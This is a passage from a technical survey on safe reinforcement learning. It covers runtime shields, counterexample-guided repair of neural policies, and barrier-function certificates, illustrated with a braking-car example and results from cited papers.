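| Old behaviour | keeps every action that is safe whatever the environment does | depends on the method; some let the designer choose what to keep |
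| After retraining | remains valid if it is generic | needs a new check and perhaps a new repair |

### The same model behind both

A shield and a repair computed from the same environment model share its errors. For example, both make the car brake at (3,2), and neither prevents the crash if the brakes fail there on ice. This agreement shows that the two computations are consistent, but it is not evidence that the brakes will work. A designer needs measurements from the real car to establish that.

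Running a shield around a verified policy can reveal some modelling errors. The shield should never intervene, so if it does, either the environment has departed from the model or the running policy differs from the verified one. At (2,2), the shield also corrects the action. On the icy road, the warning comes too late because the car is already in a losing state.

### Which method to use

Repair is the better choice for a finished policy that the designer can read and change, especially if the device has no room for another component or if a shield failure would be dangerous. It also lets the designer compare the returns of several safe policies before choosing one. A shield suits a policy that is still learning, that its supplier won't disclose, or that different teams keep replacing.

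If disturbances are likely, the designer should cover all winning states, whichever method they use. On a small model, converting the shield into a table gives this coverage without a separate component at runtime. A designer who has the resources for both methods can repair the policy, keep the shield as a backup, and log every intervention as a sign that the model or the software should be rechecked.

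## How are shields built when the states cannot be listed?

A shield needs to model only the part of the environment that the specification depends on. In Seaquest, for example, three quantities were enough, even though the agent received whole screen images. A small shield can therefore protect a very large neural network, as long as something other than the policy supplies the facts the shield needs.

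Even these few facts may take continuous values, like the speed of a real car, or have too many combinations to compute in advance. In other cases, nobody knows the environment's dynamics. Researchers have developed a different kind of shield for each of these problems.

### When the facts must be inferred

A shield can enforce only rules about what its sensors measure. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot that measures the distance to obstacles in seven directions, spaced 30 degrees apart. One metre from the robot, neighbouring beams are about 52 centimetres apart, so a table leg can stand between them undetected. The shield guarantees that the robot obeys the rules about its seven readings, but as the paper acknowledges, these rules may not cover every collision.

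If a sensor's error has a known bound, the shield can allow for it by permitting only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the reading. In the braking example, all three actions are safe at (4,2). But if the measured distance can be off by 1, a reading of (4,2) may mean the car is at (3,2), where only braking is safe, so the shield has to require braking.

Such a bound is much harder to find for a neural network that estimates distances from images. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which a network learned to locate dangerous objects in images, and the safety constraints allowed for noise in its detections. This works only while the real errors stay within the assumed noise. If the network misses the wall entirely, the shield lets the car accelerate into it.

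### Grids over continuous states

Suppose the distance d and speed v in the braking example can be any real numbers up to 4 and 2, respectively, with the actions unchanged. If a car with a speed between 1 and 2 brakes, it moves v − 1 further and then stops. The winning region therefore contains the states with d > 0 and d > v − 1.

Here a short formula describes the winning region, but for most systems no such formula is available. A designer can instead divide the states into a grid of finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state of an abstraction. An action leads from one cell to every cell the system could enter from any point in the first, under any disturbance within known bounds. The fixed-point computation for finite models then works on the cells unchanged.

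The resulting shield is safe but can be overcautious. With cells of side 0.5, the states (0.9, 1.6) and (0.6, 2) share a cell. The car can still stop from the first but not from the second, so the whole cell counts as losing. With cells of side 0.25, the two states are in different cells, and the cell containing (0.9, 1.6) is winning. Halving the side multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the car, but by 1,024 for a system with ten continuous quantities.

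In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) use such grids for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Each new obstacle changes the specification. They compute one shield per obstacle in advance, and at runtime the robot may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow. Preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would take far too long, since 20 possible obstacles have over a million combinations.

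This can create dead ends, for example when one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. A second fixed-point computation removes these states and every action that could lead to them. The shield treats everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe. It stays in use until a new shield covers the robot's current state.

In the experiments, the robot never violated the specification. The advance computation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long. The safety guarantee is absolute and has no time limit, but it requires a correct model of the robot's motion and of the largest possible disturbances. The method can fail to find a shield even when one exists. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues explain that some failures of this kind are unavoidable, because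 the general control problem for nonlinear systems is undecidable.

### Model predictive shielding

A designer may already have a simple controller that can bring the system to safety, such as one that always brakes. Model predictive shielding uses it as a backup and avoids computing a winning region. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the method to Li and colleagues and relate it to the simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering that switches between an advanced controller and a verified one. At each step, the shield does the following:

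1. Predict the state that the policy's action would lead to.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state for up to k steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a state in which the backup can stay safe forever, execute the policy's action. Otherwise, execute the backup's action.

For the car, being stopped in front of the wall is such a state. When the faulty policy selects acceleration at (3,1), the shield predicts the next state, (1,2), and simulates braking from there. The simulation ends in a crash, so the car brakes at (3,1) instead and stops at (3,0).

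Although each check covers only k steps, the guarantee has no time limit. If the shield accepts an action, the backup can still reach safety from the next state. If it rejects an action, the car follows the backup's plan, which passed the previous check. The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a state from which the backup can reach safety and the simulation is accurate. If disturbances are possible, the check must cover all of them, since a single simulated run could miss the one that causes a crash.

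The method works directly on continuous states and needs no grid, but its permissiveness depends on the backup. In the braking example, it accepts the same actions as the maximally permissive shield because no other controller can stop the car sooner. If the car could also steer around the wall but the backup only braked, the shield would reject many safe actions. Könighofer and colleagues also point out that an ordinary shield lets the policy choose among all the safe actions, whereas model predictive shielding replaces a rejected action with the backup's action.

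### Analysing only the near future

Some environments have finitely many states but still too many to analyse in advance. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a service robot in a factory that shares narrow corridors with transport vehicles. The robot chooses a direction only at crossings, so the shield can analyse the next choice while the robot is in a corridor. The shield builds a small MDP of the possible events up to the next crossing and for a fixed number of steps after it, including every move the vehicles might make. For each direction, a model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within this horizon. The shield then blocks directions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

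The 2022 version of the work tests this on two-player Snake, where the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the length of the snakes. The shield analysed 17 steps in under a second in all 200 measurements. For 20 steps, it needed up to about 3 seconds. Computing a shield in advance for a similar game took about six hours with a horizon of only 10 steps.

With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent had no collisions during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, against 54 for an agent trained without a shield. Agents based on neural networks also showed how much a policy can come to depend on its shield:

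| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty for blocked actions | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. The agents trained with a shield did not learn to avoid danger as well, even when they were penalized for blocked actions, so Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

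Online shielding controls the probability of a violation only within its horizon. Unlike model predictive shielding, it doesn't check that the system ends in a state from which it can remain safe. A car that starts at speed 5 and distance 10 doesn't crash until the fourth step, so a shield with a horizon of three steps would not detect the danger. The probabilities are also accurate only if the model of how the other players or vehicles behave is correct. The computation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the method suits only systems that can safely wait for the result.

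### Learning the model from experience

Waga and colleagues build a shield without a prior model of the environment. While the policy trains, a second algorithm learns a finite automaton from the recorded actions and observations. It starts with a separate state for every recorded history and merges states that appear to behave alike. If an action has a bad outcome in one situation, the shield can then block it in similar situations where the agent has not yet tried it.

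With little data, merging states carelessly would block many harmless actions, so Waga and colleagues merge two states only if they share a long enough sequence in the data. The shield also allows any action it has no data about, since otherwise the agent could hardly explore. As a result, the shield may not be able to prevent crashes until one has occurred.

The shield guarantees safety once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. Waga and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit for the actions the shield allows, if the agent eventually tries all of them and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. They also assume that the controller's and the environment's moves together determine the next state. The designer cannot tell from the number of training steps whether the automaton is complete.

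In a car-racing game with image inputs, the shield reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77%. In a grid where two robots could collide, the reduction was only about 20%. The final policies for the grid completed 73% of test episodes safely, compared with 80% for policies trained without a shield, possibly because the shield had also blocked useful exploration. Across the seven test environments, shielding added at most about two and a half hours to the running time.

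### Invariant sets from data

A shield can also be based on a probabilistic version of the winning region. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a set of states from which some policy can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the dynamics were known, a program could start with the set Ω of all states that satisfy the specification and compute backwards:

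p_N(x) = 1 for x in Ω,

p_j(x) = max over actions u of E[p_{j+1}(x′) | x, u] for x in Ω,

with all values equal to 0 outside Ω. Here p₀(x) is the highest achievable probability of staying in Ω for N steps. The program removes the states where p₀(x) is below 1 − ε and repeats the computation with the smaller set until nothing changes.

Since the dynamics are unknown, Hashimoto and colleagues use regression to estimate the expected values from recorded transitions. They assume a *linear MDP*, in which each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The program subtracts a safety margin from each estimate, and this margin is larger where there is less data. For continuous states, the program works on a grid and subtracts another margin for the distance between a state and the nearest grid point.

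The result is conservative with a chosen confidence, but only for a set fixed before the program uses the data. Finding a candidate set and confirming its safety with the same data would be circular, so the method uses one dataset to find the candidate and an independent one to certify it. It also needs an initial safe set so that the agent can begin collecting data.

In the experiment, an underpowered car had to build up momentum to climb a hill while staying within a range of positions and speeds. With one standard learning algorithm, the number of training runs without any violation rose from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. A second algorithm had the same improvement in safety, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20.

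These results do not test the theoretical guarantee directly, because Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the safety margin by hand. Even 30 safe runs out of 30 are consistent with a violation probability of up to about 0.12 per run. Risk also accumulates, so with ε = 0.05 the guaranteed probability of staying in the set falls to about 0.36 after 20 periods of N steps.

The shields described so far differ in what they need and what they guarantee:

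| Shield | What the designer needs | Guarantee | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | known dynamics and bounds on disturbances | absolute | none |
| Model predictive | a backup controller and a simulation that covers all disturbances | absolute | none |
| Online | a finite model with correct probabilities | probabilistic | a fixed number of steps |
| Learned automaton | enough exploration of a system without hidden randomness | absolute once the automaton covers the system, none before | none |
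| Data-driven invariant set | known features, an initial safe set and independent data | probabilistic, with a chosen confidence | N steps |

### Verification-guided shielding

All these shields run at every step, even if the policy almost never makes a mistake. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured the slowdown in Particle World, a simulation in which an agent moves to a target on a plane with obstacles. A full shield made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

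Turning the shield off would be dangerous. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and selected the five best, none of which collided in 100 random trials. A verifier still found inputs for each of the five that would make it move into an obstacle.

They use the verifier to find where the policy needs a shield. The shield can stay off in a region if the policy's action π(x) is in the allowed set A(x) for every state x there, because the shield would not change any of these actions. The faulty braking policy, for example, needs the shield in only three of the 11 winning states.

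For a neural network with continuous inputs, the method has five steps:

1. *Split the inputs.* A program called ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions and tests random points in each. If it finds no violation, it provisionally labels the region safe. If it does, it either splits the region further or labels all of it unsafe.
2. *Verify the safe regions.* Random tests can miss a violation. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, therefore searches each provisionally safe region for an unsafe input, and either finds one or proves that none exists. Regions with an unsafe input join the unsafe ones.
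3. *Merge the unsafe regions.* In Particle World, there were about 60,000 of them on average, and checking them all at every step would take too long. A clustering algorithm combines them into fewer, larger regions. These may include some safe inputs, so the shield can run more often than necessary, but never less often.
4. *Simplify the description.* A solver can turn the regions into a shorter logical formula.
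5. *Run the system.* At each step, a program checks whether the current input is in an unsafe region and activates the shield only if it is.

In Particle World, the agent reads its distance from the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, and an action is unsafe if it moves the agent further in any of those directions than the distance read. Checking a single step is enough because the agent has no momentum. For a car, which does have momentum, the verifier would have to use the full set A(x).

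Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested five agents in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation, the simulation with the seven distance sensors:

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the shield active | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
| Slowdown with a full shield | 31–40× | 4.4–4.8× |
| Slowdown with verification-guided shielding | 13–21.5× | 1.5–3.6× |
| Running time saved | 40.7–64.8% | 20.5–71.1% |

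One navigation agent used the shield in only 1.3% of its steps but was still 1.6 times slower than without it. Much of the remaining slowdown probably comes from checking whether the input is in an unsafe region. The experiments left out the fourth step because the simplified formula was slightly slower to check than the original list of regions. The slowdowns would be smaller for a simpler specification, since the shields in both simulations had to check 1,000 formulas.

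In Particle World, verification-guided shielding keeps the full shield's absolute guarantee. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi, Amir and colleagues skipped the second step to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. If 1,000 random inputs from a region include no violations, up to about 0.4% of the region could still be unsafe, based on a standard 95% confidence interval. The robot may also encounter the unsafe inputs more often than random sampling would suggest.

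Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors, much longer than all the other preparations combined, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so this step could become impractical for much larger policies.

Unlike an ordinary shield, the map of safe regions is also valid only for the policy network that Marabou checked. If that network is trained further, the designer has to verify the regions again or keep the shield on everywhere.

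## Why does repairing a neural policy by retraining lose the guarantee?

Counterexample-guided repair works on a finite model because the policy is a table. The repair program can change the action in one state without changing the others, and it runs out of actions to forbid after finitely many changes. A neural policy instead computes every action using one formula with thousands or even millions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and a program can change an action only by changing these numbers. It usually does this by retraining, which means continuing the learning process with the counterexamples as extra data or constraints.

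If the verifier finds a counterexample whenever there is one, the repair loop is still sound, meaning that any policy it returns is safe. But the loop may never reach a safe policy, even if one exists.

### An endless supply of counterexamples

Suppose a policy has a single parameter w and is safe if w ≥ x for every input x from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Setting w = 1 would repair it. The verifier returns the midpoint between w and 1 as a counterexample, and the repair program raises w just enough to remove it:

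| Round | w before the repair | Counterexample | w after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

After n rounds, w is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always below 1, so the loop never stops. Both programs work correctly, since the verifier returns a real counterexample each time and the repair program removes it permanently. As in the finite case, the verifier never checks the same policy twice, but this no longer limits the number of checks because w can take infinitely many values.

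The repairs help, and after ten rounds the policy fails on less than 0.1% of its inputs, but it never becomes safe on all of them.

### When the loop is certain to stop

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study when such a loop must end. They write repair as an optimization problem with infinitely many constraints:

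minimize J(θ) subject to f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, net_θ(x) is its output for input x, and X is the set of inputs the rule covers. The function f is at least 0 exactly when the output is allowed. J is the quantity the repair should keep low, such as the training error or the distance from the original parameters. Each repair step solves the same problem, but only for the counterexamples found so far.

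They prove that if the loop stops, the result is an optimal repair as well as a correct one. The last repair step found the best parameters under a few of the constraints, and these parameters turned out to satisfy the rest, so no other repair can do better. (If the repair step finds only a local optimum, the result is also only locally optimal.)

Whether the loop stops depends on the model, the inputs and the verifier's choice of counterexample. The "worst" counterexample is the one that violates the rule by the largest amount:

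| Model | Set of inputs | Counterexample returned | Certain to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | bounded, with flat sides | the worst | yes |
| Single neuron | a box | the worst | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | the worst | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | the worst | no |
| Even a linear model | bounded | any | no |

For a linear model, the worst counterexample is always at a corner of the input set. There are finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one that the repair has already fixed, which means no violation is left. The same argument covers a single neuron, which applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs, as long as the verifier returns a corner when several inputs are equally bad. In a whole network, however, the worst counterexample can be anywhere in the input set and can move whenever the parameters change.

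In the midpoint example, there is no worst counterexample because the inputs come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. If the rule also covered x = 1, a verifier that looks for the worst violation would return 1, and a single repair would be enough. With a verifier that returns midpoints, the loop would still run forever. Boetius and colleagues use the same rule in their proof, but their counterexamples approach 0.5, so the parameter never gets close to 1.

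With unbounded inputs, the loop can move away from the solution. In one of their examples, a single parameter θ must satisfy max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x. The repair step minimizes J = max(0, −θ), so it chooses θ ≥ 0. For any such θ, the rule fails at every x ≥ θ. Each time the verifier finds such an x, the repair step raises θ to at least x + 1, which moves it further from the best repair, θ = −1.

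These results show that a proof of termination is missing for neural networks, not that repair usually runs forever. Boetius and colleagues also repaired several networks, including ones for recognizing digits and controlling aircraft. Verifiers that returned any counterexample worked well. On the larger networks, repair with them was usually faster than with a verifier that looked for the worst counterexample, although it often took more rounds. For the digit network, repair was faster still when a quick, incomplete search found most of the counterexamples and the verifier ran only when that search found no more. Some repairs failed, and all the rules concerned a single output of the network instead of a whole run.

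A safety margin can also make the loop stop, though this argument is not from their paper. Suppose every repair step requires f ≥ m at the counterexamples, for some fixed m above 0, and that f changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, whatever the parameters are. Then no input within m/L of an old counterexample can become a new one. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that are all more than m/L apart, so the loop has to end. With a margin of 0.01 in the midpoint example, there can be at most 100 counterexamples, and six repairs are enough.

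Even with this termination guarantee, the loop can miss a repair that satisfies the rule by less than the margin. The limit on the number of rounds can also be too high to be useful in practice, since with the same margin but ten inputs instead of one, it allows about 10^20 counterexamples. For a rule about a whole run, L can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because small differences between starting states can multiply at every step. The termination guarantee also requires each repair step to solve its finite problem, which retraining cannot guarantee.

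### Fixing one state can break another

Suppose a policy computes its action as u = wx. Safety requires u to be at most −0.5 in state x = 1 and at least −0.8 in state x = 2. A table could store −0.6 for both states, but the formula needs w ≤ −0.5 for the first state and w ≥ −0.4 for the second, so no value of w satisfies both.

Suppose w starts at −0.3. The policy is then safe at x = 2, where u = −0.6, but not at x = 1. Lowering w to −0.5 fixes x = 1 but breaks x = 2, where u is now −1. If the repair program uses only the latest counterexample, it raises w to −0.4, which breaks x = 1 again, and the loop repeats these two changes forever. If it keeps both counterexamples, it can prove that this kind of policy has no repair. For a large network, however, retraining can fail to find a solution that exists, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that no repair exists.

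A more flexible formula, such as u = wx + b, can satisfy both requirements, in this case with w = 0 and b = −0.5. But a larger network is harder to verify, and it still uses the same parameters across states, so retraining can change some actions unintentionally.

An experiment by Boetius and colleagues suggests how often no repair exists. They tried to repair 100 linear models that predict where a database stores an item, so that the prediction error stayed within a limit. For linear models, only the corners of the input set matter, so they could write down all the necessary constraints at once and solve them without a loop. This method finds a repair whenever one exists. It succeeded for 72% of the models, so the other 28% had no repair. Two methods based on the repair loop succeeded for only 58% and 30%, so they missed many repairs that did exist.

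### From single outputs to whole runs

A temporal safety specification adds a further problem, because the verifier has to follow the policy and its environment over many steps. Many controlled systems are *hybrid*, meaning they combine continuous motion with sudden switches, like a car that changes gear. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. This is because a hybrid system can carry out any computation, by storing numbers in its continuous quantities and updating them with its switches, and no algorithm can decide for every computation whether it ends.

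Practical verifiers therefore often use reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If this set includes no unsafe state, the policy is safe. If it does, the policy may be unsafe or the set may just be too large, in which case there is no real counterexample to repair. The alternative is *falsification*, which searches for a violating run without trying to cover every possibility. Manganaris and colleagues explain that falsification is effective at finding faults but guarantees nothing if it finds none.

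Removing a counterexample also becomes harder. The repair program must simulate the whole run again to check whether a change to the parameters has made a starting state safe. Retraining relies on gradients, which measure how the result responds to small changes in the parameters. Over a long run, these gradients can become too large to be useful because the policy acts at every step and the effects multiply.

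Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a *safety critic* to get around this. It is a second learned model, which estimates how close a run from a given state will come to a violation. The value it estimates is

V(s) = min c(s_t) over the steps t = 0, …, T of the run from s,

where c is at least 0 exactly in the safe states. In the braking example, c could be d − 1. The faulty policy's run from (4,0) ends in a crash at d = 0, so V is −1. After the repair, the car comes to rest at d = 1, so V is 0.

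The method assumes an environment without randomness and works as follows:

1. The verifier finds starting states that lead to a violation and adds them to a list.
2. The repair program retrains the critic to give a negative value to every state on the list from which the current policy still fails.
3. It retrains the policy to earn a high return while the critic's value stays at or above 0 for all states on the list.
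4. It checks the policy's real runs from these states and repeats steps 2 and 3 if any of them fail. Otherwise, the verifier checks the new policy.

Errors in the critic cannot make the result incorrect, because the loop stops only when the verifier finds no counterexample, but they can keep the loop from stopping. After the policy changes, the program retrains the critic on the new policy's failures, and the critic may become inaccurate on the old ones. The policy can then return to its original parameters, and the cycle repeats. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data, which prevents this cycle but does not guarantee that the loop ends.

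They leave experiments to future work, so the paper has no evidence of how often the method succeeds. They expect it to produce less cautious policies than methods based on abstraction, but this is also untested.

### Learning from a safety controller

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a runtime shield, called a safety controller, to generate the training data. The controller accepts an action only if some sequence of later actions would keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps. The basic repair runs the policy with this controller, records the actions that the system executes, and trains the policy to imitate them. It repeats this, training on all the data collected so far, until the controller no longer intervenes in a new batch of runs.

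This stopping rule tests a sample of runs, so Zhou and colleagues claim only that the repaired policy is safe "with high probability". Each batch had 20 runs in one of their experiments and 10 in the other. If the runs are independent and a batch has no interventions, the share of future runs with an intervention could still be as high as about 17% after 20 runs, or about 31% after 10, based on a standard 95% confidence interval.

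What they do prove concerns performance. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes at least once, twice and three times in a run of H steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the original policy was optimal, the interventions raise the expected cost of a run by at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃(H − 1)H/2.

With H = 100 and ε₃ = 0.02, the last term alone is 99, almost the maximum possible loss for a run. The theorem therefore gives a poor estimate of the actual loss, but it shows why a policy that perfectly imitates the safety controller could still perform badly.

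To reduce this loss, a second version of the repair computes safe runs that stay as close as possible to the original policy's behavior, and trains the policy on those. The experiments compared both versions. In Mountain Car, a simulation of an underpowered car climbing a hill, the rule limited the car's speed at the top. In a simulated roundabout, the car hit a patch without friction and had to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it.

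| Policy | Mountain Car: steps to the top | Roundabout: average speed | Roundabout: average distance from the middle of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (breaks both rules) | 83.8 | 8.0 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original with safety controller | not reported | 7.1 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Basic repair | 89.3 | 7.5 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Repair close to the original | 84.9 | 7.9 m/s | 0.63 m |

Both repaired policies followed the rules in the reported runs, and the one that stayed close to the original policy lost very little performance. After the experimenters removed the slippery patch, the policy from the basic repair briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, on a road that the original policy had handled well. The other repaired policy stayed in its lane.

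In the roundabout, the safety controller took an average of 0.39 seconds per computation, but the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. Repairing the policy makes the controller intervene less often, because the system first simulates the policy a few steps ahead and uses the controller only if the simulation predicts a violation. If the designer keeps the safety controller after the repair, any guarantee still comes from the controller and its model of the car, not from the repair.

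### Preserving what already works

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) looks for a repair that fixes as many failing starting states as possible, and requires that it break none that already work. The original policy meets this requirement, even though it fixes nothing, so the problem always has a solution.

The method divides the starting states into small regions and tests 100 random states in each. Verisig, a verifier that uses reachability analysis, also tries to prove each region safe. The repair algorithm, ISAR (Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair), then makes small random changes to the network's parameters. It generally keeps changes that improve the runs from a failing region, and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. But it rejects every change that makes a tested state in a protected region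 fail. Repaired regions become protected too.

Verisig runs only before and after the repair because it is slow. It took an average of 233 seconds per region in one experiment and 1,960 in the other, so checking all regions on 40 processors would take about 3 hours and 12 hours. The repair itself protects a region only through the tested states, which doesn't guarantee that Verisig can still prove the region safe afterwards. In both experiments, Verisig still proved every protected region safe. If it had failed, the designer could have gone back to the original policy.

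One experiment used an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other used Mountain Car with a time limit of 110 seconds for reaching the top. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, respectively. Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with the same random search without protection:

| | Proved safe | No failure found, but no proof | Failure found | Earlier proofs lost |
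|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Underwater vehicle (2,000 regions)** | | | | |
| Before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | |
| Without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 |
| **Mountain Car (900 regions)** | | | | |
| Before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | |
| Without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues report that ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for Mountain Car. A region counts as repaired if none of its 100 tested states fails, but up to about 3.6% of its states could still be unsafe. The share of regions with a proof rose only from 7% to 9% for the underwater vehicle and from 41% to 52% for Mountain Car.

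ISAR protects only the regions that were proved safe before the repair or repaired along the way. In Mountain Car, it repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 regions had a failure afterwards. The extra ten must have come from the 11 regions that had passed the tests but that Verisig had not proved safe.

Lu and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient-based training with the same protection. It made no progress in either experiment because every step it tried broke at least one protected state. ISAR avoided this problem by trying random changes, but on Mountain Car it repaired fewer failing regions than the unprotected search, which repaired 189.

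### Repair from fuzz-testing data

All these methods need a model of the environment, or at least a verifier or safety controller built from one. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) uses only tests to repair policies that play Super Mario Bros. from screen images. Fuzz testing generates a large variety of inputs by randomly changing existing ones.

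The method first searches for one successful run through a level. Whenever the search loses a life, it goes back to an earlier point and tries something else. These points become test cases because they are close to danger. The method then randomly changes the successful run to produce many other successful runs. If the policy fails a test, the method retrains it on parts of these runs from around the failure, mixed with the policy's own experience so that the change isn't too abrupt, and then tests it again.

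Tappler and colleagues repaired a policy that had trained for 15,000 episodes, with two rounds of 5,000 more. They repeated the repair five times on each of two levels and compared it with 15,000 episodes of additional ordinary training:

- *Level 3, 31 test cases.* After one round, the policy failed almost no tests but still earned little reward, because it lost its life at a place that no test covered. When the experimenters added successful runs from around that place, the second round raised the reward and kept test failures rare. Additional ordinary training improved neither safety nor reward.
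- *Level 4, 16 test cases.* The first round fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, so the policy became less safe overall. The second round fixed most of these, and only one test case still failed, in three of the five repetitions. Additional ordinary training could also make the policy less safe.

The method proves nothing about the policy, and level 3 shows that a policy can pass nearly all its tests and still fail in cases between them. Level 4 is a larger version of the conflict in u = wx, where fixing one state broke another. But the method needs only the reward each run earned and whether the run violated safety, not a model of the game or even its exact state, so it can repair policies for which no verifier is available.

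## Can a certificate or a simpler substitute policy give the guarantee instead?

Even after a neural policy has been retrained, a verifier still has to follow it through many steps to prove it safe. A *certificate* is a function of the state with conditions that, if they all hold, prove every run safe, and a program can check these conditions without following whole runs. A designer can also replace the neural policy with a simpler one that a verifier can analyse completely.

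### Barrier functions

Suppose a real car is d metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. Its brakes can reduce the speed by up to b metres per second each second. Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the car would stop with

h = d − v²/(2b)

metres to spare. During full braking, d and v²/(2b) both fall at the rate v, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking with h ≥ 0 therefore never goes past d = 0. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², it needs 400/10 = 40 metres. The single inequality h ≥ 0 replaces an infinite list of winning states.

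A safe policy doesn't have to brake fully all the time. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, give three conditions for a *barrier function* B under a given policy:

- B ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B < 0 in every unsafe state.
- dB/dt + B ≥ 0 in every state where B ≥ 0, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under the policy.

The third condition lets B fall, but only at a rate of at most B. The fall slows down as B approaches 0, so B never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the car, let B = h and let a be the acceleration. Then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), and the third condition becomes a ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s this gives:

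| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (keep speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A shield could use the same limit and lower any acceleration that exceeds it.

The proof also needs B to have a nonzero gradient wherever B = 0. Otherwise, a function that is 0 for all d ≥ 0 and −d² beyond the wall would meet all three conditions for any policy, including one that never brakes.

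### Training a policy and a certificate together

For most systems, nobody knows a formula like h. A learning program can instead represent both the policy and the certificate as neural networks and train them together:

1. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, which is positive whenever one of the conditions fails at a training state. For the second condition, for example, the loss at an unsafe state x is max(B(x), 0).
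2. A verifier searches the whole state space for states where a condition fails.
3. If there are none, the policy is safe and the loop stops. Otherwise, these states join the training data and the loop returns to step 1.

If the learner starts from a faulty policy, this is a form of counterexample-guided repair. A counterexample in this loop is a state where the policy and the certificate together fail one of the certificate's conditions, and it does not necessarily lead to a crash. Suppose a policy coasts until h has fallen to 1 metre and then brakes fully, so the car always stops 1 metre from the wall. B = h fails the third condition for this policy because, at 20 m/s and 50 metres from the wall, h is only 10 metres and falls at 20 m/s. For speeds up to 20 m/s, B = 1 − e^(−5h) meets all the conditions for the same policy.

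Finding a certificate therefore proves that the policy is safe. Failing to find one does not prove that the policy is unsafe, because the learner may have missed the right function or the chosen network may be unable to represent it. The loop is also not guaranteed to stop, for the same reasons as retraining without a certificate.

Step 2 requires a model of the system. Yu and colleagues treat the dynamics as unknown and replace the verifier with a monitor, which watches simulated runs and records states where the conditions fail. They tested this on a delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones, with an eight-dimensional state:

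| Drone policy | Time spent in safe states | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time with the third condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on unsafe states only | 96.61% | not applicable | not applicable |
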